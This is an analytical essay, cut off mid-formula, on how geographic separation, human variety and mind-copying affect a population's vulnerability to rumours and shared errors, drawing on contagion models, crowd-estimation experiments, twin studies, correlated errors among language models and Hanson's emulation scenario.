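Even a manipulation that works on everyone can only fool the people it reaches. Most people in history lived too far away to hear any given prophet, swindler or rumour. Others heard the message in a language they didn't understand, or heard it months later along with the news that it was false. All of these people may have been just as vulnerable as those who were fooled.

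The failure correlations calculated so far leave out this protection because they are based on people facing the same situation. Suppose everyone in ten villages has an identical mind and a certain rumour would fool them all. If a preacher tells the rumour to all ten villages at once, everyone is fooled. If it instead has a 20% chance of reaching each village independently, all ten are fooled only about once in ten million times (0.2¹⁰). On average, eight villages escape and can correct the other two.

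### Similar people in separate places

In November 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa, less than 100 miles away, turned ships back and recorded no deaths from the disease. The people of the two territories had the same ancestry, language and way of life, so separation was almost certainly why their death tolls differed.

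Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) ran a similar test of people's judgements. More than 14,000 visitors to a website listened to songs by little-known bands and could download the ones they liked. The website randomly assigned visitors either to choose without seeing other people's choices or to join one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The worlds therefore contained the same kinds of people, yet they produced different hits. One song ranked 26th of 48 among visitors who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another.

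But the best songs rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well. Separation made the groups differ in choices that came from following others, but not in those that people would have made anyway. It should therefore protect a population well against rumours and fashions, but poorly against errors that each group would make by itself, such as blaming witches for illness.

*A normative theory of luck* concludes that when popularity feeds on itself, parts of a crowd can be foolish while the crowd as a whole is wise, provided people are influenced only by those they are connected to. But separation can also keep corrections out, as it did for Chinese scholars who thought the Earth was flat until the Jesuits arrived.

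### How far a belief spreads

Most people live somewhere between complete separation and all listening to the same preacher. They pick up beliefs from one another, much as they catch diseases. Epidemiologists use R0 for the number of people each case infects while everyone is still susceptible. If R0 is 3, one believer convinces three people, who convince nine. In a population where everyone is equally susceptible, the number of new believers in each round stops growing once two thirds hold the belief. By then, two of the three people a believer would have convinced already hold it, so each believer convinces only one more.

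*Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2020) models the effect of varying susceptibility. Each person has a susceptibility *x*, which averages 1 across the population. Someone at 2 is twice as likely to catch the belief from the same contact as someone at 1. After a total exposure of *k*, the probability that a person with susceptibility *x* has escaped is e^(−*xk*). The most susceptible people tend to catch the belief first, so the remaining population is more resistant.

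Let *S* be the share of people who have escaped so far, and *S*′ the same share with each person weighted by susceptibility. Each new believer then convinces R0 × *S*′ others, and growth stops when this number falls to 1. Montalbán and colleagues assume that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves that runs from nearly uniform to very lopsided. In that case *S*′ = *S*^(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its average. Solving R0 × *S*^(1 + CV²) = 1 gives:

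share affected when growth stops = 1 − R0^(−1/(1 + CV²))

At a CV of 1, the most susceptible fifth of the population has just over half of the total susceptibility. The table uses an R0 of 3. The last column, calculated from the same model, is higher because existing believers keep convincing people for a while after growth stops.

| CV of susceptibility | Affected when growth stops | Affected in the end |
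|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone alike) | 67% | 94% |
| 1 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |

Variety helps with or without a gamma distribution. *Population Susceptibility Variation and Its Effect on Contagion Dynamics* (2020) proves that, for a given R0, a uniform population always needs the largest share infected before a contagion starts to wane. Very strong variation can stop a contagion early. In an example in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, with an R0 of 2.5 and a CV of about 3.2, the contagion stops growing once 8% of people have been infected, and 14% are infected by the end.

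The San Diego phishing tests give a rough idea of how much people vary in susceptibility. In the tests, 56% of employees clicked at least once, against about 65% if all had been equally susceptible. Fitting a gamma distribution to that share gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.75. With that much variation, a contagious belief with an R0 of 3 would stop growing once about 50% of people had caught it, and about 77% would eventually catch it. Clicks don't pass from one employee to another, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that ordinary human variety would slow a contagious belief without stopping it.

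The comparison holds R0 fixed, which in some cases makes variety look better than it is. In a population made up of copies of one sceptic with a third of the average susceptibility, R0 would be 1 instead of 3, and the belief would not take off.

### Whether beliefs spread like diseases

The model applies only if beliefs pass mainly from person to person, as some have. In the summer of 1789, rumours that bandits were coming to destroy the harvest spread across much of France. The historian Georges Lefebvre traced them from village to village and found that they moved at about walking pace and largely missed some provinces, such as Brittany.

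Most messages don't spread this way. Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein (2012) studied sharing on seven online services and found that the vast majority of chains ended within one step of the person who started them. Such messages have an R0 far below 1 and need a broadcaster to reach a large audience. When everyone hears the same broadcast, resistant people have no chain to break, so variety among listeners affects only how many of them believe the message.

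People's differences must also last if they are to give lasting protection. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, measured how much faster transmission fell, as people caught the virus, than it would have in a uniform population. They call this the immunity factor, which is 1 for a uniform population and replaces 1 + CV² in the formula above. The factor was between 4 and 5 in parts of the US hit hard by the first wave of 2020, but they estimated a long-term value of only about 2. With an R0 of 3, the epidemic would seem to have stopped growing for good once 20–24% of people had been infected, but the lasting threshold would be 42%.

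The gap arose because people's social lives change. Someone who stayed at home in April might go to parties in August, which could lead to new waves of infection. *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves* reproduces such waves, and long plateaus, in a model where each person's social activity varies over time. Vulnerability to a false belief probably varies over time too, so people who resisted a rumour once may believe it when it returns.

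Separation also protects people only if those who have given up a belief rarely take it up again. Montalbán and colleagues show that if recovered people are more than 1/R0 times as likely to catch an infection as they were at first, it never dies out and everyone eventually catches it, repeatedly. For a belief with an R0 of 3, that would happen if former believers were more than a third as easy to convince as newcomers.

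Montalbán and colleagues also assume that people mix at random, but most people talk to others like themselves. A belief might spread easily within a credulous group but not beyond it. Variety can still help when mixing is more realistic. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, modelled a population that varied in age and social activity, and calculated a herd immunity threshold for COVID-19 of about 40%, well below earlier estimates.

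Even for diseases, it is hard to know how much people vary in susceptibility. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, call the effect almost impossible to measure. There is therefore much better support for the direction of the effect on beliefs than for its size.

### When variety starts a cascade

In the epidemic model, one contact can be enough to convince someone. But many people act only after they see enough others do so, and then variety among people can make things worse. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled a crowd in which each member has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in.

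Suppose each person in a crowd of one hundred will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all one hundred are rioting. If everyone instead had a threshold of 5, no one would start, even though this crowd would be far less cautious on average than the first, whose average threshold was 49.5.

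The varied crowd's riot is fragile. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after one broken window. The uniform crowd is safe until five people start rioting, and then everyone else joins at once. Five people would seldom start rioting by chance, but an agitator who knew the threshold would need to hire only five.

Separation would protect the varied crowd in this example. If its members were split at random into ten rooms of ten, where they could see only one another, the person with threshold 0 would still break a window, but the person with threshold 1 would have only a one in eleven chance of being in the same room. If that person were elsewhere, nobody would follow. At most ten people would riot, because nobody in the other nine rooms would start.

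Cascades can also free people from an error or a tyranny. The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October and more than 100,000 a week later, many of whom would probably not have marched first. If everyone privately rejected the official story but waited for five others to say so, they would all stay silent indefinitely. A varied population includes people who will speak first, but also people who will start a riot.

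### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see others' estimates after making their own. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

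The students began with a shared bias towards low answers. Their typical first answer was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. Seeing others' answers made each group's answers much less varied but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, or outside it, while the students became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that explains how this can happen:

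squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their answers

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people answer 50, 70, 90 and 110. Their average is 80, so the group's squared error is 400. The individuals' average squared error is 900, and the variance of their answers is 500. If each person moves halfway to the average, the answers become 65, 75, 85 and 95. The variance falls to 125 and the individuals' average squared error to 525, but the group's squared error is still 400. All four may feel reassured by the closer agreement, though the truth now lies outside the range of their answers.

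Simon Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data found that influence can make a group's members more accurate on average without making the group wiser. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) adds that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the groups.

In a larger experiment, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017, *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*) randomly assigned people to networks or to a control group in which nobody saw anyone else's answers. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate even as the answers became more alike. In centralised networks, where one person had far more influence than the rest, the average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

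Becker's explanation is that people with more accurate answers tend to give more weight to their own opinion, so the group drifts towards them. This can reduce even a shared bias, but only if some people are less biased than others and resist influence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that if nobody does, influence gathers the answers around the biased one and gives a misleading impression of agreement.

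Equal influence isn't always best either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few first answers were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a simple average gives those few answers too much weight. When the first answers formed a bell curve, equal influence did better. Contact reliably makes people's answers more alike, but its effect on accuracy depends on who influences whom and how their first answers were spread.

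### Whether separation is shrinking

News travels faster than it used to. The French rumours of 1789 moved at walking pace. Before Washington Mutual, an American bank, failed in 2008, its customers withdrew about $17 billion over roughly ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. A correction that took two days to prepare would have helped at Washington Mutual but not at Silicon Valley Bank.

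The economist Robin Hanson worries about a slower loss of separation. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he claims that the world's cultures are much less varied than they were centuries ago, face much weaker selection and change much faster from within. He is concerned with norms and status markers rather than songs or technology. One person can try a new song, but one couple can't easily change how many children their neighbours consider respectable. Norms like these improve mainly when whole cultures with bad norms shrink or die out and others replace them. With few cultures left and hardly any dying out, Hanson argues, harmful norms can spread everywhere and persist. He thinks falling birth rates are one result, though he calls the underlying drift away from healthy norms plausible but "not obviously" real.

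Hanson's post gives no measurements of cultural variety, and the existing ones conflict. David Harmon and Jonathan Loh (2010) calculated that the world's linguistic diversity fell by about 20% between 1970 and 2005, as speakers of small languages switched to large ones. The decline supports Hanson and also removes a barrier that once slowed rumours. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged worldwide, especially on tolerance and self-expression, although neighbouring countries had become more alike. The surveys span only a short part of the period Hanson has in mind, but they cover the kind of norm he is writing about.

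Birth rates are weak evidence for his explanation. They have fallen steeply in countries as different as Iran, Italy and South Korea. A norm may have spread around the world, or separate cultures may have responded in the same way to longer schooling, contraception and children's better chances of survival. In the second case, the cultures could still be as varied as ever.

Selection between cultures has often meant famine and conquest, so weakening it also has a benefit. Cultures can drop a harmful norm without dying out, as Britain did when it repealed its witchcraft laws. Hanson's argument depends on how often they do so without a rival to imitate, which nobody seems to have measured.

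### Writing with the same chatbots

Hundreds of millions of people now get information, advice and wording from a few AI systems. The opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that this is making people more alike. The strongest evidence concerns writing. When people use a language model to polish essays, news articles or online posts, the results become more similar in complexity, and the writer's politics, personality, sex or age becomes harder to predict from the text. In creativity experiments, people who used ChatGPT produced more detailed ideas, but their ideas were more alike.

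Writing with a model can also shift the writer's opinions, at least when the model is deliberately slanted. In one study, researchers gave people a writing assistant set up to favour or criticise social media. The writers tended to take the assistant's side, and a survey of their own views afterwards showed some of the same shift.

The evidence on reasoning is mostly about the models themselves. Sourati and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of rich Western societies. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet followed users over long periods to see whether people who rely on such a model come to reason like it. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, the university's summary of the article, Grimmett reports the researchers as saying that cognitive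 diversity is already shrinking worldwide, which goes further than these studies can support.

But a population could lose this protection, even if people's minds stayed the same, if many of them got their answers from the same place. Suppose that people answering alone are wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, so the majority of a large group is practically always right. Now half of them start to rely on a chatbot that is wrong only 10% of the time. The average error rate falls from 20% to 15%. But whenever the chatbot is wrong, so are the half who rely on it and a fifth of the rest. Together they make up 60% of the group, so the majority is now wrong on one question in ten.

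In practice, some of the chatbot's errors would be ones people already make, and some users would check its answers or consult a different chatbot. Using different chatbots would help only partly, since Spiro's three models from three companies made highly correlated errors. People who never ask a chatbot would be more valuable to everyone else, because their mistakes would not come from one.

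## What copies of one mind would share

Nobody has copied a human mind, so nobody can measure how often copies would make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied several close substitutes. A person who answers the same question on two different days has nearly the same mind each day. Identical twins share their genes and, usually, a childhood. Two instances of one AI model are copies, though not of a person.

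### One person guessing many times

In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) compared averaging one person's guesses with averaging different people's. They used 1.2 million guesses from a contest that the Dutch casino chain Holland Casino ran in late 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects a transparent container held, and whoever came closest won or shared €100,000. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

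A few enormous guesses can distort an ordinary average. In 2013 the container held 12,564 pearls, and the average guess was 74,936. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore worked with logarithms, which treat a guess of half the true number as just as wrong as a guess of double. The average of the logarithms, converted back into pearls, was 10,168, or 19% too low.

They split the error of each guess into three parts:

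error = shared bias + individual bias + occasion noise

Let μ be the shared bias, τ² the variance of individual bias across people and σ² the variance of occasion noise. Averaging *n* guesses leaves these squared errors:

- *n* different people, one guess each: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/*n*
- one person, *n* guesses: μ² + τ² + σ²/*n*

As *n* grows, the noise disappears in both cases, but individual bias disappears only if the guesses come from different people. Averaging unlimited guesses by one person still leaves an error of μ² + τ², the same as averaging one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² people.

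Van Dolder and van den Assem randomized the order of each person's guesses to remove the effect of practice. They found that averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people, so individual bias varied about twice as much as occasion noise. In the original order, where later guesses benefited from practice, the figure was 1.59 to 2.06 people.

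In a population of copies, the original's bias becomes a shared bias. If the original overestimates numbers of pearls, every copy will too, and averaging the guesses of a million copies will not remove the bias.

The contests give a rough idea of how much this would matter. In 2013 the first guesses of people who guessed more than once had an average squared error of 3.12 on the log scale. The crowd's 19% shortfall is a log error of −0.21, which squares to 0.045, the shared bias's part of the 3.12. Dividing the rest two to one gives about 2.05 for individual bias and 1.03 for noise. The table applies the same method to 2015, when first guesses had an average squared error of 3.45 and the crowd's estimate was 86% too high.

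| Who guesses | Squared log error, 2013 | Squared log error, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited copies of one random person | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited copies of ten people | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited copies of a hundred people | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited different people | 0.04 | 0.39 |

A squared log error of 3.1 means a typical guess is wrong by a factor of about six. At 2.1 the factor is about four, and at 0.25 it is about 1.6. These figures are approximate because they combine different samples. The 3.12 comes from people who guessed more than once, the 19% from all guesses, and the two-to-one ratio from people who guessed at least five times.

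In 2013, copying one person removes only a third of the squared error of a single guess, while copying ten people removes more than nine tenths of it. In 2015, adding different people stops helping much sooner. The crowd's average beat only about half of the individual guesses that year, and adding more people would not have brought it closer to the truth. The crowd guessed too low in 2013 and 2014 and too high in 2015, so this shared bias depended on what was in the container, not on a general human tendency to guess high or low.

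The table is based on an original chosen at random. If individual biases followed a bell curve on the log scale, about one person in nine would have had a smaller average error in 2013 than the whole crowd, so copies of that person would have beaten it. But nobody could have identified such a person without first counting the pearls.

One person guessing twice differs slightly from two copies guessing once each. People remember their first guess and may stick to it, which makes their guesses more alike than copies' guesses would be. They may also deliberately spread their guesses to improve their chance of winning, which makes the guesses less alike. Players could also ask their friends.

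Van Dolder and van den Assem point out that everyone in the contest saw the same container, so people could differ only in how they understood the task, what they saw and how good they were at geometry. They expect individual bias to matter more in many other judgements. A manager's past employers, reading and temperament, for example, all affect her forecast of next year's sales, and her copies would share all of them.

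### Identical twins

Economists compare identical and fraternal twins to estimate how much genes and upbringing explain differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, the greater similarity of identical twins must come from their genes. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, explain that doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations gives the share of variation that genes account for.

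Suppose scores for some bias correlate at 0.30 between identical twins and at 0.17 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 26% of the variation (twice the 0.13 difference) and a shared upbringing for 4% (the rest of the 0.30). The other 70% comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement noise.

According to *Problem Solving* (2014), a press column, the economist David Cesarini and three colleagues in Sweden studied decision biases by sending a survey about financial habits to 25,000 Swedish twins. They studied 11,000 of them, a third of whom were identical. Genes accounted for 20 to 30% of the variation in attitudes and behaviour around money. The biases included the conjunction fallacy, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and a preference for whatever option is the default. Upbringing explained only a small share of the variation, so identical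 twins' answers could not have correlated at much more than 0.2 to 0.3. One twin's bias would then be a weak predictor of the other's.

Twins seem more alike in how they invest their own savings. Cronqvist and Siegel (2014), in *The genetics of investment biases*, found that genes explained up to 45% of the variation in investors' biases that remained after accounting for observable characteristics. They used Swedish tax records of more than 30,000 twins from 1999 to 2007, according to ASU News' *Genes may play a role in your investment choices*. The biases included putting too much money into a few investments, preferring domestic securities to foreign ones and refusing to sell securities that had lost value.

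Measurement noise makes twins look less alike than they are, which may explain part of the difference between surveys and savings. Kettlewell and colleagues combined earlier studies of risk aversion and found that genes accounted for 25% of its variation. They then ran their own experiment with real money and modelled people's careless and inconsistent answers separately. In that experiment, genes accounted for 36 to 48% of the variation and a shared upbringing for another 8 to 15%. These estimates imply a correlation of roughly one half between identical twins' underlying attitudes to risk. But the results depended heavily on the method, and in some versions genes had almost no influence. For patience, their preferred method attributed none of the variation to genes and a third to upbringing.

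Copies of one mind would share both genes and upbringing, so it makes no difference to them which of the two a trait comes from. They would also share the individual experiences that twins don't. By the age of 40, one twin may have been through a divorce and the other may have spent ten years working in a bank, but two copies of a 40-year-old would have the same memories. When people take a bias test twice, their scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.78, depending on the bias. This is a better guide to how similar newly made copies would be than the correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between twins. The difference suggests that much of what makes someone's biases stable comes from that person's own life, though the two sets of figures come from different tests.

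### Instances of one AI model

Researchers can study actual copies of an AI model. Two instances of the same model differ only in their instructions and in the randomness used to generate their answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as how much water a city uses in a year, and collected 2.5 million answers. Like the casino study, they separated the error a model repeated each time it answered a question from the error that varied between answers. The repeated error accounted for about 91% of the variance. Asking one model a question thirty times and averaging the answers reduced its error by only 1.7%.

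The errors in two answers correlated at 0.91 when both came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of minds, thirty answers from one model count as 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would count as only 1.65. So the models were already very alike before any copying. For instance, all 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that each model repeated.

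In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong on a question choose the same wrong answer. They studied 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

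Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the results of Kim and colleagues imply that when two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. For one pair from different companies, the figure was 99.9%. Nobody has announced a connection between those two models, but one may well be derived from the other.

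Errors can be even more alike on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to show how this similarity could affect applicants. Twenty firms fill the same kind of job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If all the firms use one model, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interviews. If each firm ranks applicants at random, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) get none. When each firm picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak applicants whom any sensible firm would reject,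 so the simulation does not show how many were rejected because of a shared mistake.

### Attempts to make copies differ

Telling copies of an AI model to think differently has mostly failed to get them to make different mistakes. If it worked, a population of copies would be fairly easy to protect from shared mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes having eight instances of one model vote on answers to competition mathematics problems. The instances were told to use different strategies, such as beginning with small cases or working backwards from the goal. This didn't help, and the model kept making the same systematic mistakes. No change of instructions moved the score by more than about two points, while swapping a weaker model for a stronger one raised it by eight.

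More randomness did not help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased it, the models' answers became about four times as spread out, but the error of a team's average changed by about 1% at most. They also let teams of five instances read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The spread within a team fell by 93%, but the instances' shared error hardly changed. Similarly, the students in Zurich who saw one another's guesses came to agree more without their groups becoming more accurate.

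Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had only 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of the five. No mixture of models did better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

Like identical twins, models can share a design and training without being exact copies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares two models that differed only in the random numbers used in their training. Their errors were far from identical, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, but more alike than those of different models, which had an average correlation of 0.24. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families.

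Language models seem to agree less on errors when they differ in how they produce their answers, rather than in what the answers mean. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from 38 models and measured how much each pair of models differed in the meanings and the patterns of their answers. To compare patterns, they tested how much space a file-compression program could save by storing one model's answer together with the other's. The program needs less space for two texts that share habits of phrasing and order.

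They then tested the models on ten sets of questions and measured how often each pair made the same mistake, after allowing for chance. The pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared errors about as often as the pairs that differed least (0.139 against 0.141 on their scale). The pairs that differed most in pattern shared about half as many as those that differed least (0.086 against 0.167). This is only an association, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that differ in pattern would make a team more reliable. But it is a reason not to judge a population's variety by its members' opinions, since ten copies of one lawyer could argue different sides of a case and all overlook the same clause in the contract.

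A population can at least avoid counting copies as separate witnesses. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that a large family of near-identical models contributes about one independent vote, although an ordinary count gives every member a vote. Suppose a town consists of 900 copies of one woman and 100 other people. In an ordinary vote, the copies win whenever they agree, even if all the others know better. If each family first settles on one answer and then casts one vote, the copies together have one vote in 101. The proof in *Hidden Clones* requires each family to be right more often than wrong, so the method cannot fix an error that most families share.

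These results support the claim that copies of a human mind would fail together more than different people do, but they are a poor guide to how much more. One model's answers varied much less than one person's guesses at the casino. Unlimited repetition removed about a third of a person's squared error but only a tenth of a model's, so human copies would probably differ more from moment to moment. Different people also seem to be less alike than different models on at least some tasks, such as when students and coding agents wrote programs from the same specification, so copying one person would lose more variety. Finally, the AI tests mostly measure ignorance and bad reasoning, such as wrong answers about Colombian law, rather than susceptibility to persuasion.

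### How copies would grow apart

At the moment of copying, the copies would share even occasion noise. If the original was tired, drunk or in love when someone recorded her brain, every copy would start out that way too. This would make the copies particularly vulnerable to a swindler in the first hours. They would begin to differ as soon as they saw and heard different things.

The casino guesses suggest how quickly this short-lived likeness fades. Two guesses a person entered at the same time correlated at more than 0.8. The correlation fell with more time between guesses and levelled off at about 0.5 after several weeks. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the temporary part of the correlation halves about every eight days. A correlation that started at 0.8 and levelled off at 0.5 would therefore be 0.65 after eight days and 0.54 after 24. They warn that players chose when to guess,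 so people who waited longer may have differed in other ways that explain part of the pattern.

Even at a correlation of 0.5, unlimited copies are worth only two different people. The contest lasted seven weeks, so it cannot show what would happen over years, but the twin studies give some idea. Copies that had lived apart for decades would probably still be at least as alike as identical twins, because they would share their genes, their childhood and some of their adult life. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.45 imply that unlimited copies would then be worth about two to five different people.

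Some kinds of experience seem to weaken inherited tendencies. Cronqvist and Siegel found that people who had worked in finance showed less of their genetic predisposition to investment biases, and that identical twins raised together often invested very differently because of their separate experiences. Barnea, Cronqvist and Siegel (2010) report in *Nature or nurture* that family influence on investing is noticeable among the young and disappears as they gain experience. A copy who went into banking might therefore lose a bias toward risky shares that a copy who became a gardener would keep.

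Experience probably corrects mainly the errors it reveals. An investor who loses money on a tip learns that the tip was bad. Estate agents, by contrast, rarely learn that a listing price has swayed their valuation, and years of practice left them nearly as easy to sway as students. If copies all had the same unnoticed error, living separate lives would not necessarily reveal it to any of them.

The shared vulnerabilities most likely to fade are those that depend on a person's present situation. If one copy were lonely and another happily married, a fake dating profile would work only on the first. Opinions would drift apart too, as copies read different newspapers and made different friends. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of human clones, predicts that clones of one person would often disagree about politics and religion, since genes have relatively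 little influence on either. Those clones are more like twins born at different times, whereas copies of an adult mind would start with the same politics and religion, so they would take longer to disagree.

Other vulnerabilities would probably last. Separate experience would not remove weaknesses that nearly all humans share, such as becoming disoriented when flying through cloud, because people with different experiences have them too. Inborn weaknesses peculiar to the original would also last. At most about one person in 4,000 can have a seizure from flashing lights, but if the original were one of them, flashing lights could cause seizures in every copy.

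Copies could choose new passwords, but they could not change their old memories as easily. They would all remember the name of the original's first love, what her father said before he died and what she was most ashamed of at school. Someone who learned these memories from one copy could use them in a message that would seem equally personal to all the others, which would not be possible with a population of strangers.

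How far copies diverged would also depend on how they lived. A thousand copies who all worked as programmers, lived in one city and talked mostly to one another would have much more similar experiences than copies who scattered across the world and took up different trades. Copies of one person might tend to choose similar lives, since they would start with the same tastes and skills.

Copies who stayed in touch could learn more from one another's mistakes than strangers could. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* describes hypothetical clans of clones whose older members pass on ways of coping with the quirks and weaknesses they share. If one copy gambled away his savings, the others would have unusually good reason to stay out of casinos. But one of them has to fall for a scam before the others can hear about it, so if a scam reached them all on the same day, nobody could warn the others in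 time.

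## How much worse a population of copies would be

Copies of one mind would share many weaknesses, but according to the monoculture argument, a population copied from a few originals would be little worse off than humanity is now. Whether that is true depends on how many originals there are, and on whether the population faces random hazards or attacks chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

### A thousand originals

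Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a population of copied emulations, which he calls "ems". In his scenario, ems do almost every job more cheaply than people can, and employers copy only the best workers. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* gives the example of a company that fills a thousand programming vacancies by finding one very good programmer and copying her a thousand times. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks a few hundred to a thousand originals would supply all the variety the economy needs, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies of each.

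Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, so clans would invest, shop and bargain as units and share legal liability. A clan might coach its members through a voice in the head, using records of how similar copies had fared. It might also discourage open disagreement so that its members keep feeling like one person. These habits would make a clan efficient, but they would give a swindler one trusted channel to billions of people who seldom contradict one another.

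Hanson's critics have raised the problem of sameness only briefly. In *Hanson's Predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why computer viruses couldn't harm ems as germs harm people, and whether innovators copied from so few people would be too alike to innovate much. He also doubts that ems would form clans, because he expects them to identify with the humans who own them. That would not make them safer, since copies can fall for the same trick without feeling any kinship.

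Some of the danger does not depend on copying. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that if most of the population were digital, a breach of computer security could lead to mass murder or to someone altering people's minds. Alexander worries about employers who control the switches to their workers' reward centres. Emulations of eight billion different people would be as exposed as copies of one person to an attacker who can edit their files. Variety can help only against exploits that work through what a mind sees, hears and reads.

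Hanson's thousand originals would probably be less varied than a thousand people chosen at random. He expects successful ems to be smart, religious, conscientious and agreeable, among other things. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) questioned 66 people who had taken part in a French television version of Milgram's experiment, and found that the more conscientious and agreeable ones had given stronger shocks. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that employers who select workers for these traits may also be selecting for obedience.

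### Random hazards

Suppose that a rumour starts by accident and each original falls for it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If an original falls for it, so do all of its copies. If there are *k* originals with equal numbers of copies, the share of the population lost is the share of originals who fall for the rumour. The expected loss is *p* for any number of originals, and the variance of the loss is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. The table uses a *p* of 10%.

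| Originals | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 points | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.5 points | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 10% | 3 points | practically none |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 points | practically none |

Copying doesn't change the average loss, but it raises the chance of losing everyone. Ten originals are enough to make that chance tiny if their failures are independent.

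Clans would probably differ in size, so a given number of them would do less to reduce variation in losses than the same number of equal clans. If the second-largest of a thousand clans were half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size of the largest, and so on, the largest would hold 13% of the population. Losses would then vary as much as they would with 34 equal clans.

Some hazards also fell far more people than others, and then the failures of different originals are not independent. If θ is the share of people whom a hazard fells, the variance of the loss becomes:

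Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/*k*

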